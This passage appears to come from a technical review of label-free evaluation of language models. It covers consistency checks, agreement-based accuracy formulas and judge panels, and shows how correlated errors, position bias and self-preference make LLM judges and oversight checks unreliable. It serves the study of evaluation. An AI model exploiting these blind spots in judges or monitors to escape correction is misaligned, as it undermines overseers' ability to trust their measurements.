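| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks did well on both sets, but the negation check correlated in the wrong direction on the news questions. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined profit measure was only slightly more informative than an unrelated test. A second measure of the same violations, based on statistical error, had stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The study covered only a few models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation may not hold among models of similar ability.

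Making a forecaster consistent does not make it accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes both the negation and the rewording checks. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate about actual outcomes. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

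A contradiction also doesn't show which answer to change. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Lowering the second figure to 40% would remove the contradiction, but the first figure may be wrong instead. The paper proposes comparing the evidence and reasoning behind the two estimates. It describes such contradictions as the norm when a model gets each question separately. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two consistency measures for outcomes of the same event. A likely reason is that a model can more easily keep its probabilities consistent when it sees the possible outcomes together.

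### Judges that contradict themselves

Swapping the order of two answers tests whether a judge is consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to thirteen judges, using 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability, and in the hard set they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. GPT-5 Chat did so on 14% and 44%.

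The researchers also calculated how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. If a true ranking exists, the judge made at least that many mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 4.1 changes per question on the hard set, so at least 14% of them were wrong. Nearly all of these changes come from the order effect, because contradictory verdicts on a quarter of the 15 pairs alone require at least 3.75. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, added very little.

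On 599 labeled questions, judges that needed more changes also made more errors, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88 across the thirteen judges. This makes the check a cheap way to reject bad judges, since a full run costs less than $7. But a judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score because it would never contradict itself.

Feng and colleagues argue that people are inconsistent too, since human verdicts conflicted on 33% of the hard pairs. However, they gave the two orders to different people, so this figure measures how often people disagree with each other, whereas the models' figures measure how often a model contradicts itself.

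A judge's scores can also conflict with its own comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Llama 3.1 70B rated answers on a five-point scale and compared them in pairs. The two methods conflicted on 23.3% of pairs, for example when the answer with the lower score won. In 15.2% of groups of five answers, the comparisons contradicted each other, mostly because of ties. A judge might call A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C.

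Much of this comes from rounding, since two answers of slightly different quality can both get a 4. *TrustJudge* instead has the judge rate answers on a 100-point scale and averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. That reduced the conflicts between scores and comparisons to 14.9%. Using probabilities in a similar way for the comparisons reduced contradictory groups from 15.2% to 4.4%, but agreement with human-checked labels rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

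Some judges pass a consistency check because they are biased. A judge that always picks the first answer, for example, gives the same verdict every time an evaluator repeats the comparison in the same order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covered 21 judges and 541,000 judgments, found that highly repeatable verdicts often masked severe position bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether judges change their verdicts when they should. The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring edits that didn't affect the quality being judged, but only 0.319 for responding to small edits that did.

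### Accuracy estimated from uncertainty

Even a single answer can show a model's uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so an evaluator with access to these probabilities can see how strongly it favors each option in a multiple-choice question. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The accuracy of a calibrated model equals the average probability of its chosen answers, so the evaluator can calculate it without an answer key.

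Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 12 ways of estimating a model's score without labels for the test questions. Their benchmark, AEBench, uses ten datasets, and the main results come from one small model, Llama 3 8B. When they used the model's average confidence as the estimate, it was off by 28.7 percentage points on average. Overconfidence, which the researchers blame, can't explain all of this error. On one reading test, the model's true score was 94% and the error was 68 points, so the estimate must have been far too low. For written answers, they computed confidence from the probability of the whole text, which can differ from the probability that the answer is right.

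Other methods in the comparison learn from labeled questions. The evaluator measures the model's uncertainty and its score on many labeled sets, fits a line through the results, and uses the line to estimate the score on a new set. One measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$. Entropy is highest when the model finds every option equally likely. The best combination of uncertainty measures had an average error of 3.36 points. But an evaluator who ignored uncertainty and assumed that the model would score the same as on the labeled questions would have had an average error of 3.50 points.

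Uncertainty therefore added almost nothing when the new questions resembled the labeled ones, but evaluators need such estimates most when the questions differ. When Hu and colleagues took the labeled questions from a different dataset, the errors ranged from about 3 to 26 points. Those figures are for the method that worked best on each pair of datasets, which an evaluator without labels could not have identified.

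An unfamiliar language is a more promising case, because a model's uncertainty may vary more from question to question. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, tested 11 models on 12 varieties of Turkic languages, with English and Russian for comparison. Three measures together explained 75% of the variation in accuracy on languages left out of the fitting: how much the model's entropy varied, how well its vocabulary covered the language, and how it scored on English and Russian tests. Each model's average accuracy alone explained 44%. The English and Russian scores require labels, though not in the language under study.

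Uncertainty can also help an evaluator decide which grades to check. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) puts a range around each of a judge's scores, and scores with wider ranges tended to have larger actual errors (rank correlation 0.58). A team with little expert time could use it to review the grades with the widest ranges.

Sensitivity to rewording has a weaker record as a guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues report mixed results of their own and cite Raj and colleagues, who found little or no correlation between sensitivity and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it however the evaluator words the question. In *ReasonerRank*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) rank models by the consistency of their answers, explanations and supporting evidence, and report better results than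 earlier label-free methods. A model could still rank well by arguing coherently for false answers.

### Mistakes that repeat

A test with known answers can show how many errors repeating the questions would miss. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar questions, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers calculated from the six runs that, on average, these five models would have an 86% chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

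To get a family right by this measure, a model must give 16 correct answers. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would do this about 61% of the time. If it instead answered each question either always correctly or always incorrectly, the figure would be about 89%. The actual result is much closer to 89%, so most of these models' errors recur when they answer the same question again.

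This is clearest for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8% of the time on one try and at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions. After one wrong answer, its next three were almost always wrong too. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 68.7% and 83.6%, so a wrong answer was followed by three more only about half the time. Repeating questions would therefore expose many of the weaker model's errors but few of the stronger model's, unless the stronger model's wrong answers differed from run to run, which these figures don't measure.

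Asking similar questions revealed more errors than repeating the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of individual questions correctly on all four attempts, but it answered all the questions correctly in only 92.4% of the families of four similar questions. When a strong model failed on a family, it usually missed only one of the four questions. An evaluator without the answers could not use all of this information, because questions in a family can have different correct answers.

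These failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. People working without tools also made mistakes. They tried one question per family and got 91% right.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Larger models made much fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many of these repeated errors, or more. All four types of error detection that the paper tested performed poorly on repeated errors. However, different models often repeat different errors, and adding evidence from a second model improved detection.

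## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

A second model can expose a mistake that the first one repeats every time, provided the two haven't learned the same mistake. With three models whose errors are independent, an evaluator can calculate each model's accuracy from the rates at which they agree with one another, without knowing any of the correct answers.

### The calculation for three models

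Suppose three models answer the same yes/no questions. Model $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and its mistakes are independent of the others'. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so models $i$ and $j$ agree at the rate

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

It helps to replace each accuracy with $q_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a model that is always wrong. Substituting $p_i = (1+q_i)/2$ gives

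$$2a_{ij} - 1 = q_i q_j$$

One pair of models gives one equation with two unknowns. If two models agree on 74% of the questions, their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, or 100% and 74%. Three models form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve model 1 and dividing by the other one removes $q_2$ and $q_3$:

$$q_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}$$

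Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of $2a_{ij}-1$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $q_1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$ and model 1 is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives $q_2 = 0.6$ and $q_3 = 0.4$, so model 2 is right 80% of the time and model 3 is right 70% of the time.

The equations have a second solution, with every $q_i$ negative and accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, because the three models would agree exactly as often if they all reversed every answer. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the models do better than chance. Assuming this for one model is enough, because the equations then determine the signs of the other two $q_i$. The assumption is safe for ordinary questions, but not for questions selected because they mislead models in the same way.

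Agreement also gives a less precise estimate than an answer key. With 500 questions, the margin of error for model 1 is about 7 points, compared with 2.6 points with an answer key. Matching that precision would take about seven times as many questions, which may still be cheaper than paying experts to answer 500.

The formula can also give a wrong estimate when models are more accurate on one answer than on the other. Suppose three models are always right when the correct answer is yes but guess when it is no, and half the questions have each answer. Each model is right 75% of the time, and each pair agrees 75% of the time, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. All their mistakes fall on the same half of the questions, so the models are wrong together more often than they would be if their mistakes were spread evenly over all the questions.

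When a question has many possible answers, two models rarely give the same wrong one by chance. Their agreement rate $a_{ij}$ is then close to the product of their accuracies, $p_i p_j$, so $p_1$ is roughly $\sqrt{a_{12}a_{13}/a_{23}}$. This version has only one solution, but it overestimates accuracy if many wrong answers come from one common misconception.

### Estimating answers and error rates together

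Doctors faced the same problem before language models existed. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often each observer made mistakes in compiling patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their method allows any number of answer categories and a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, so an observer may often miss a symptom but rarely invent one. Applied to language models, it works like this:

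1. Start with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote on each question.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key and estimate how often each model gives each answer when a particular answer is correct.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to every question, with more weight on the models that now look reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

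The weights can overturn a majority. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and the method estimates one model's accuracy at 90% and two others' at 60%. If the first model answers yes and the other two answer no, the probability of yes is proportional to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the probability of no is proportional to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Yes therefore has a probability of 80%.

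Dawid and Skene call the procedure a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that best explain the observed answers, but those rates can still be wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested a related method for repeated classifications by a language model, including in a simulation where the classifier was worse than chance. In that simulation, the method without labels ranked the items worse than random, with an AUC of 27 (a random ranking scores 50). Adding labels for 10% of the items raised the AUC to 72.

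For yes/no questions, an evaluator can also solve for the error rates directly. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) does this for three classifiers, each of which can have different accuracies on the two answers. The unknowns are these six accuracies and the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. The classifiers can answer a question in eight combinations, from yes-yes-yes to no-no-no, and the frequencies of these combinations give seven independent equations. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the equations have exactly two solutions, and the evaluator needs outside knowledge to choose between them. For example, the task in one of the paper's datasets was to identify people in US census data with incomes above $50,000, and the evaluator could choose the solution in which such people are the minority.

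Scoring models against the majority vote is simpler but gives the wrong result even when errors are independent. The three models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would score 89%, 85% and 77%, because each model's vote helps decide the answers it is scored against. Majority-vote estimates always look plausible, whereas the equations sometimes give impossible values, showing that an assumption is false. For example, if models 1 and 2 share so many mistakes that they agree on 90% of the questions instead of 74%, the three-model formula gives model 1 an accuracy of 102%. If they agree on 80%, the formula gives plausible but wrong accuracies of 95%, 84% and 68%.

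Corrada-Emmanuel used such failures to discard groups of classifiers whose errors were too closely related. Some of the remaining groups gave estimates within about 1%, but even small correlations could cause large errors. The classifiers had separate training examples and saw different features of each item, which is unusually favorable. It is much harder to make language models' errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

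### What the counts prove without independence

If two models disagree on even one question, they can't both be perfect, but if they agree on every question, they could have any level of accuracy, from all right to all wrong. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this difference to work out which accuracies are possible, without assuming anything about how the models' errors are related.

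His example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from a benchmark called MT-Bench. The researchers who built the benchmark preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first answer 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties. Suppose there are three types of pair (first answer better, second answer better, and tie), and both graders were right on more than two-thirds of the pairs of each type. Since GPT-4 chose the first answer only 4 times, the first answer could be better in at most 5 pairs. Similarly, the second answer could be better in at most 14 pairs, because the researchers chose it only 10 times, and at most 4 pairs could be ties, because GPT-4 called only 3. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 pairs, so at least one grader must have been right on two-thirds or fewer of the pairs of at least one type.

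Corrada-Emmanuel reports a stricter limit of 46% instead of two-thirds, but these counts don't support it. If the correct verdicts were 6 for the first answer, 15 for the second and 4 ties, both graders could have been right at least two-thirds of the time on every type.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) proposes alarms for faulty judges, based on the limits that agreement between judges places on their possible accuracy. Such an alarm never goes off falsely if the questions have correct answers and the calculation is right. But it can't identify which judge is at fault, and it never detects judges that agree on a wrong answer.

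### Models that rank one another

Evaluators who only want a ranking can have the models grade one another. An early method, from *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024), relies on the idea that an expert and a reasonably knowledgeable person will both recognize a novice. It takes three models at a time and has each judge which of the other two gave answers closer to its own. The model that both others place last is ranked worst. A fast version then replaces that model with the next one, while a slower version compares every possible triplet and gives more weight to judges that have done well themselves.

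The weakest model is certain to come last if

$$p_3 < p_1 + p_2 - 1 - m$$

where $m$ is the largest share of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer. If the better two have accuracies of 90% and 80% and never share a wrong answer, the third must be below 70%. The method often works when this condition fails, but the condition shows why close competitors are hard to rank. With accuracies of 80%, 79% and 78%, it offers no guarantee.

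On news summaries, the slower version's ranking scored 0.889 for agreement with the ranking from reference summaries, on a scale where 1 is perfect and the top places count most. A simpler method, which scored models against the phrases most common in all their summaries, reached 0.805. The triplet methods did badly in a simulation with few possible answers, such as yes or no. There, the best of 25 models was right only half the time, so the others were worse than chance, and the worst models agreed most with one another. This is an example of the second solution of the three-model equations.

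Judges that compare two answers at a time need a way to turn their verdicts into a ranking. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics that gives each competitor a score and makes its chance of winning depend on the difference between scores. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability factor $\gamma_k$ for each judge $k$:

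$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers model } i \text{ to model } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores of the two models. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets every $\gamma_k$ to 1. If the scores differ by 1, a judge with a factor of 1 prefers the better model 73% of the time, a judge with a factor of 3 does so 95% of the time, and a judge with a factor of 0.1 does so only 52% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the scores and factors that together make the observed verdicts most likely. Reversing the signs of all the scores and factors would leave every probability unchanged, so the researchers require the factors to be positive. This means that they too assume the judges beat chance.

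The researchers compared the results with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. With ten judges and twenty models, the judge-aware ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 for the unweighted ranking. A model's position typically differed from the human ranking by about half a place with the reliability factors and 1.4 places without them. GPT-4 rose from third to first, which matches the researchers' view that it was the best model at the time, but it scored 0.728 against 0.725 for the runner-up, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

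In another test, the researchers combined two good judges with six poor ones. Adding the reliability factors raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. The reference came from the same judge-aware method applied to all the data, so this shows that the method needs less data to reach its own final ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

Xu and colleagues warn that the factor measures how sharply a judge separates models along the fitted ranking, not whether its verdicts are correct. If most judges prefer long answers, the ranking will favor long-winded models, and the judges with the strongest preference for length will look most reliable. CoEval's judge weights have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues' framework also assumes that judges err independently once their reliability is known. In simulations, ignoring differences in reliability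 made the results "more confidently wrong" as data accumulated, because the margins of error shrank around a biased score. Ignoring shared errors would have the same effect.

### How well peer scores track known answers

The scores that models give one another can closely track their accuracy against an answer key. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models grade one another's answers from 1 to 10 without seeing which model wrote them. Each model's score excluded the grades it gave itself. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the models' average peer scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.904. On 611 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.873. The grades that models gave themselves correlated much less closely with accuracy, at 0.538 on TruthfulQA.

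With only twelve models, the margin of error for the 0.904 is from about 0.69 to 0.97. Both tests are also old and public, so the judges may have been trained on the questions, and judges do best on questions they could answer themselves.

The same twelve models also wrote 420 questions, many of them open-ended. One of the researchers graded 540 answers to 45 of these questions, and the grades correlated with the peer scores at only 0.520. This isn't directly comparable with 0.904, because it was calculated from single answers, while 0.904 was calculated from averages over hundreds of questions, in which random grading errors largely cancel. Most of the answers were also good, which leaves less variation to correlate. Still, this grading is the only direct check on the open-ended questions, and it relies on one person's judgment.

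Judges can more easily reward something other than correctness on open-ended tasks. The grading criteria for creative and subjective questions, for example, were coherence and usefulness instead of factual accuracy. Models can also make the same factual error. In the human check, eleven answers to questions about current events accepted a false description of a conference. The judges had no web access, so they could not check the description.

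When models rank each other's answers, the rankings may reflect what people like in an answer more than whether it is correct. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models rank all six answers to each question, then combined the rankings into the single ranking that conflicted with them least. On GSM8K, the order of the models under this method correlated at 0.941 with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, while their order by accuracy correlated with those preferences at only 0.319. However, the six models had similar ability, so their order by accuracy may depend a lot on chance.

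For creative writing, the overall correlation with human preferences was also high, at 0.914, but correlations for individual questions were lower and varied widely. Averaging over many questions seems able to recover a shared preference from unreliable verdicts. It can't establish that the preferred stories are better, since there is no answer key. *League of LLMs* reports 70.7% consistency in which models ranked highest, but a stable ranking is even weaker evidence of quality, because biased judges can also be consistent.

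### A second model's surprise as a sign of error

Accuracy estimates and rankings describe a model's average performance. A second model can also help to find the particular answers that are likely to be wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and a second model, the checker, read the question and the answer. The checker doesn't write anything. The researchers look only at the probability $p_t$ that it assigned to each successive piece of the answer, and calculate its surprise, known as perplexity:

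$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of pieces. If the answer is a single piece of text with a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if the probability is 0.01, it is 100. In the paper's illustration, a model confidently gives 1942 as the year in which the United States entered the Second World War. Its own uncertainty gives no warning, but a checker that expects 1941 finds the answer surprising.

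Gorbett and Jana also measured the checker's entropy, a measure of how unsure it was while reading, regardless of what the answer said. The table compares these signals with alternatives. Each figure is an AUC for separating wrong answers from right ones, averaged over pairs in which the checker was clearly more accurate. MMLU is the predecessor of the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, and TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, which the models answered with and without a source text.

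| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's perplexity | 74.9 | 67.9 | 76.1 | 62.3 |
| Checker's entropy | 62.8 | 75.9 | 73.7 | 62.1 |
| Checker's probability that the answer is correct, when asked | 51.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 60.3 |
| Checker writes its own answer, and the two are compared | 75.6 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 89.8 |
| First model answers ten times, and its answers are compared | 61.1 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 72.8 |

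Asking these small checkers directly whether an answer was right worked little better than a coin toss on three of the four tests, although their surprise contained useful information. Having the checker write its own answer worked better than either of the new signals on all four. The difference was largest on GSM8K, where an answer includes several steps of working and a checker's surprise may come from the wording instead of the mistake. The advantage of the new signals is that reading an answer takes much less computation than writing one. None of these figures gives a model's accuracy, because the evaluator would still need labels to decide how much surprise indicates an error.

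A stronger checker helped on some tasks but not clearly on others. On TriviaQA, perplexity detected errors better when the checker was much more accurate than the model it checked (correlation 0.63, p = 0.03). GSM8K showed no clear relationship, and neither did MMLU (0.12, p = 0.71), where some of the best results came from models of similar size made by different developers. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a trivia checker needs to know facts that the first model lacks, while on MMLU it is enough that the two models make different mistakes. With only about a dozen pairs of models, the MMLU result doesn't exclude a moderate benefit from a stronger checker.

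All the models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, and no checker was less accurate than the model it checked. But an evaluator testing the strongest available model has only weaker or equal checkers to choose from. The study came closest to this situation when Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, where their accuracy differed by one point. The checker's perplexity had an AUC of 42, worse than random, while Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUC of 84.7 on the same answers.

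## When models make the same mistakes

The three-model formula fails when models share mistakes, and its results can still look perfectly normal. Take three models that answer 90%, 80% and 70% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, with independent errors. Then add new questions, making up a tenth of the enlarged test, on which all three give the same wrong answer. Their true accuracies fall to 81%, 72% and 63%. But they agree on every added question, so their agreement rates rise from 74%, 66% and 62% to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%. The formula then gives

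$$q_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.532 \times 0.388}{0.316}} \approx 0.81$$

which means an accuracy of 90% for the first model. The other two come out at 83% and 74%. These estimates are 9 to 11 points too high. They are close to the 91%, 82% and 73% that the models would have scored if their shared answers had been right, because the agreement rates are the same in both cases.

Models have correlated errors when they get the same items wrong more often than chance and item difficulty would predict. Measuring the correlation requires questions with known answers.

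### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and Hugging Face (349 models). When both models in a pair got a question wrong on Helm, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

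Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. In the study's regression for Helm, coming from the same company added about 2 points to a pair's rate of shared wrong answers, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 13.5. On Hugging Face, the same company added 6.6 points, the same underlying architecture 7.6, and higher accuracy about 5. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

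Two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing else in common, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is how often two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give to the answer options. $c_{exp}$ is how often they would agree if they had the same accuracies but answered independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the incorrect options. Suppose two models each get 80% of ten-option questions right. Independent models would agree on 64.4% of them, so if these two agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.106/0.356, or about 0.30.

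Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Faulty answer keys could explain part of it. When the key is wrong and two models give the correct answer, both studies count this as a shared mistake, and more accurate models give the correct answer more often.

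Shared mistakes also bias models used as judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high and more accurate models scored too low. The less accurate models gained because mistakes they shared with the answer key counted as correct.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge 39 models' written answers without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's written answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and it tended to be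 weaker for larger judges. Much of the bias therefore remains when judges are kept from grading their own answers, which is the usual remedy for self-preference.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Many evaluators combine the verdicts of several judges, called a panel, hoping that the judges' individual mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

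For each judge, the study recorded a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct verdict, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. The average, $\phi$, was 0.391. To see what this means for a panel, suppose that $k$ judges' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair has correlation $\phi$. The average of their errors then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)\phi]}{k}$$

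while the average over $n$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry the same information as the panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/\phi$. Five judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, and even an unlimited number of judges this similar would be worth less than 2.6.

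The study also simulated a panel in which every judge kept its error rates but made its mistakes independently. The simulation used separate error rates for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. The table compares the simulated panel's majority vote with the real panel's. SNLI is the same task with other sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose which of two explanations better fits two observations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two replies. All figures except the effective votes are percentages of items judged correctly.

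| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were correct, compared with the 99.99% expected if errors were independent. If an evaluator had accepted unanimous verdicts without checking them, about one in eleven would have been wrong.

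More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels, scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below a plain majority vote. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires labels, scored 72.2%. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

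Changing the instructions didn't make the judges more independent either. Rewording the prompt, listing the labels in reverse order or adding randomness to the answers left the panel equivalent to 2.15 to 2.17 independent votes. Telling the judges to reason step by step reduced that number to 1.94.

Comparing a panel with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because evaluators need labels to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, which is the score an evaluator could expect from picking one at random. The panel scored 72.0%, or 4.5 points higher. Using a panel protects against choosing a bad judge, even if the panel is only slightly more accurate than a good one.

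### Why the number of votes depends on the question

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 newer models on the same three language tasks and measured the panel's size in three ways.

| What the panel is compared on | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong verdicts | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Estimating how people's labels divide | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.45 |
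| Variety of the judges' deviations from people | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The first row uses the formula from the nine-judge study, and more than three times as many judges were still worth about two votes.

The second row shows how well the panel reproduces human disagreement. If 60 people out of 100 choose "implies", 30 choose "neither" and 10 choose "contradicts", a good panel should split its votes in roughly the same way. The researchers measured the squared difference between the panel's shares and the human shares, then calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would do equally well on average. For MNLI the result was 2.3 labels, and adding unlimited judges of the same kind would raise it only to about 2.4.

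The third row measures how many different directions the judges err in. With the 60–30–10 split, the first measure counts both "neither" and "contradicts" as wrong, but the two answers depart from the human shares in different ways. The third row's formula also averages the squares of the correlations instead of the correlations, which gives a larger result. If every pair of 32 judges had a correlation of 0.4, the first formula would give 2.4 votes and the squared version 5.4.

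The first measure suits an evaluator who wants the correct verdict on each item, and the second suits one who wants to predict how people's verdicts would split. The third can mislead on its own, because judges can err in many different directions and still be far from the human answer on average. It is more useful for choosing which judges to combine.

### Disputed labels and human raters

Both panel studies rely mainly on language tasks where the "correct" answer is whatever most people chose, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. This is a serious objection to the figure of 51 items that all nine judges got wrong. On 22 of them, fewer than half the people agreed on any label, and on average 35% of people chose the same answer as the panel. Some of the unanimous verdicts that counted as wrong probably have the same explanation.

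But ambiguity can't explain the whole effect. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes, more than 2.18 but still far from nine.

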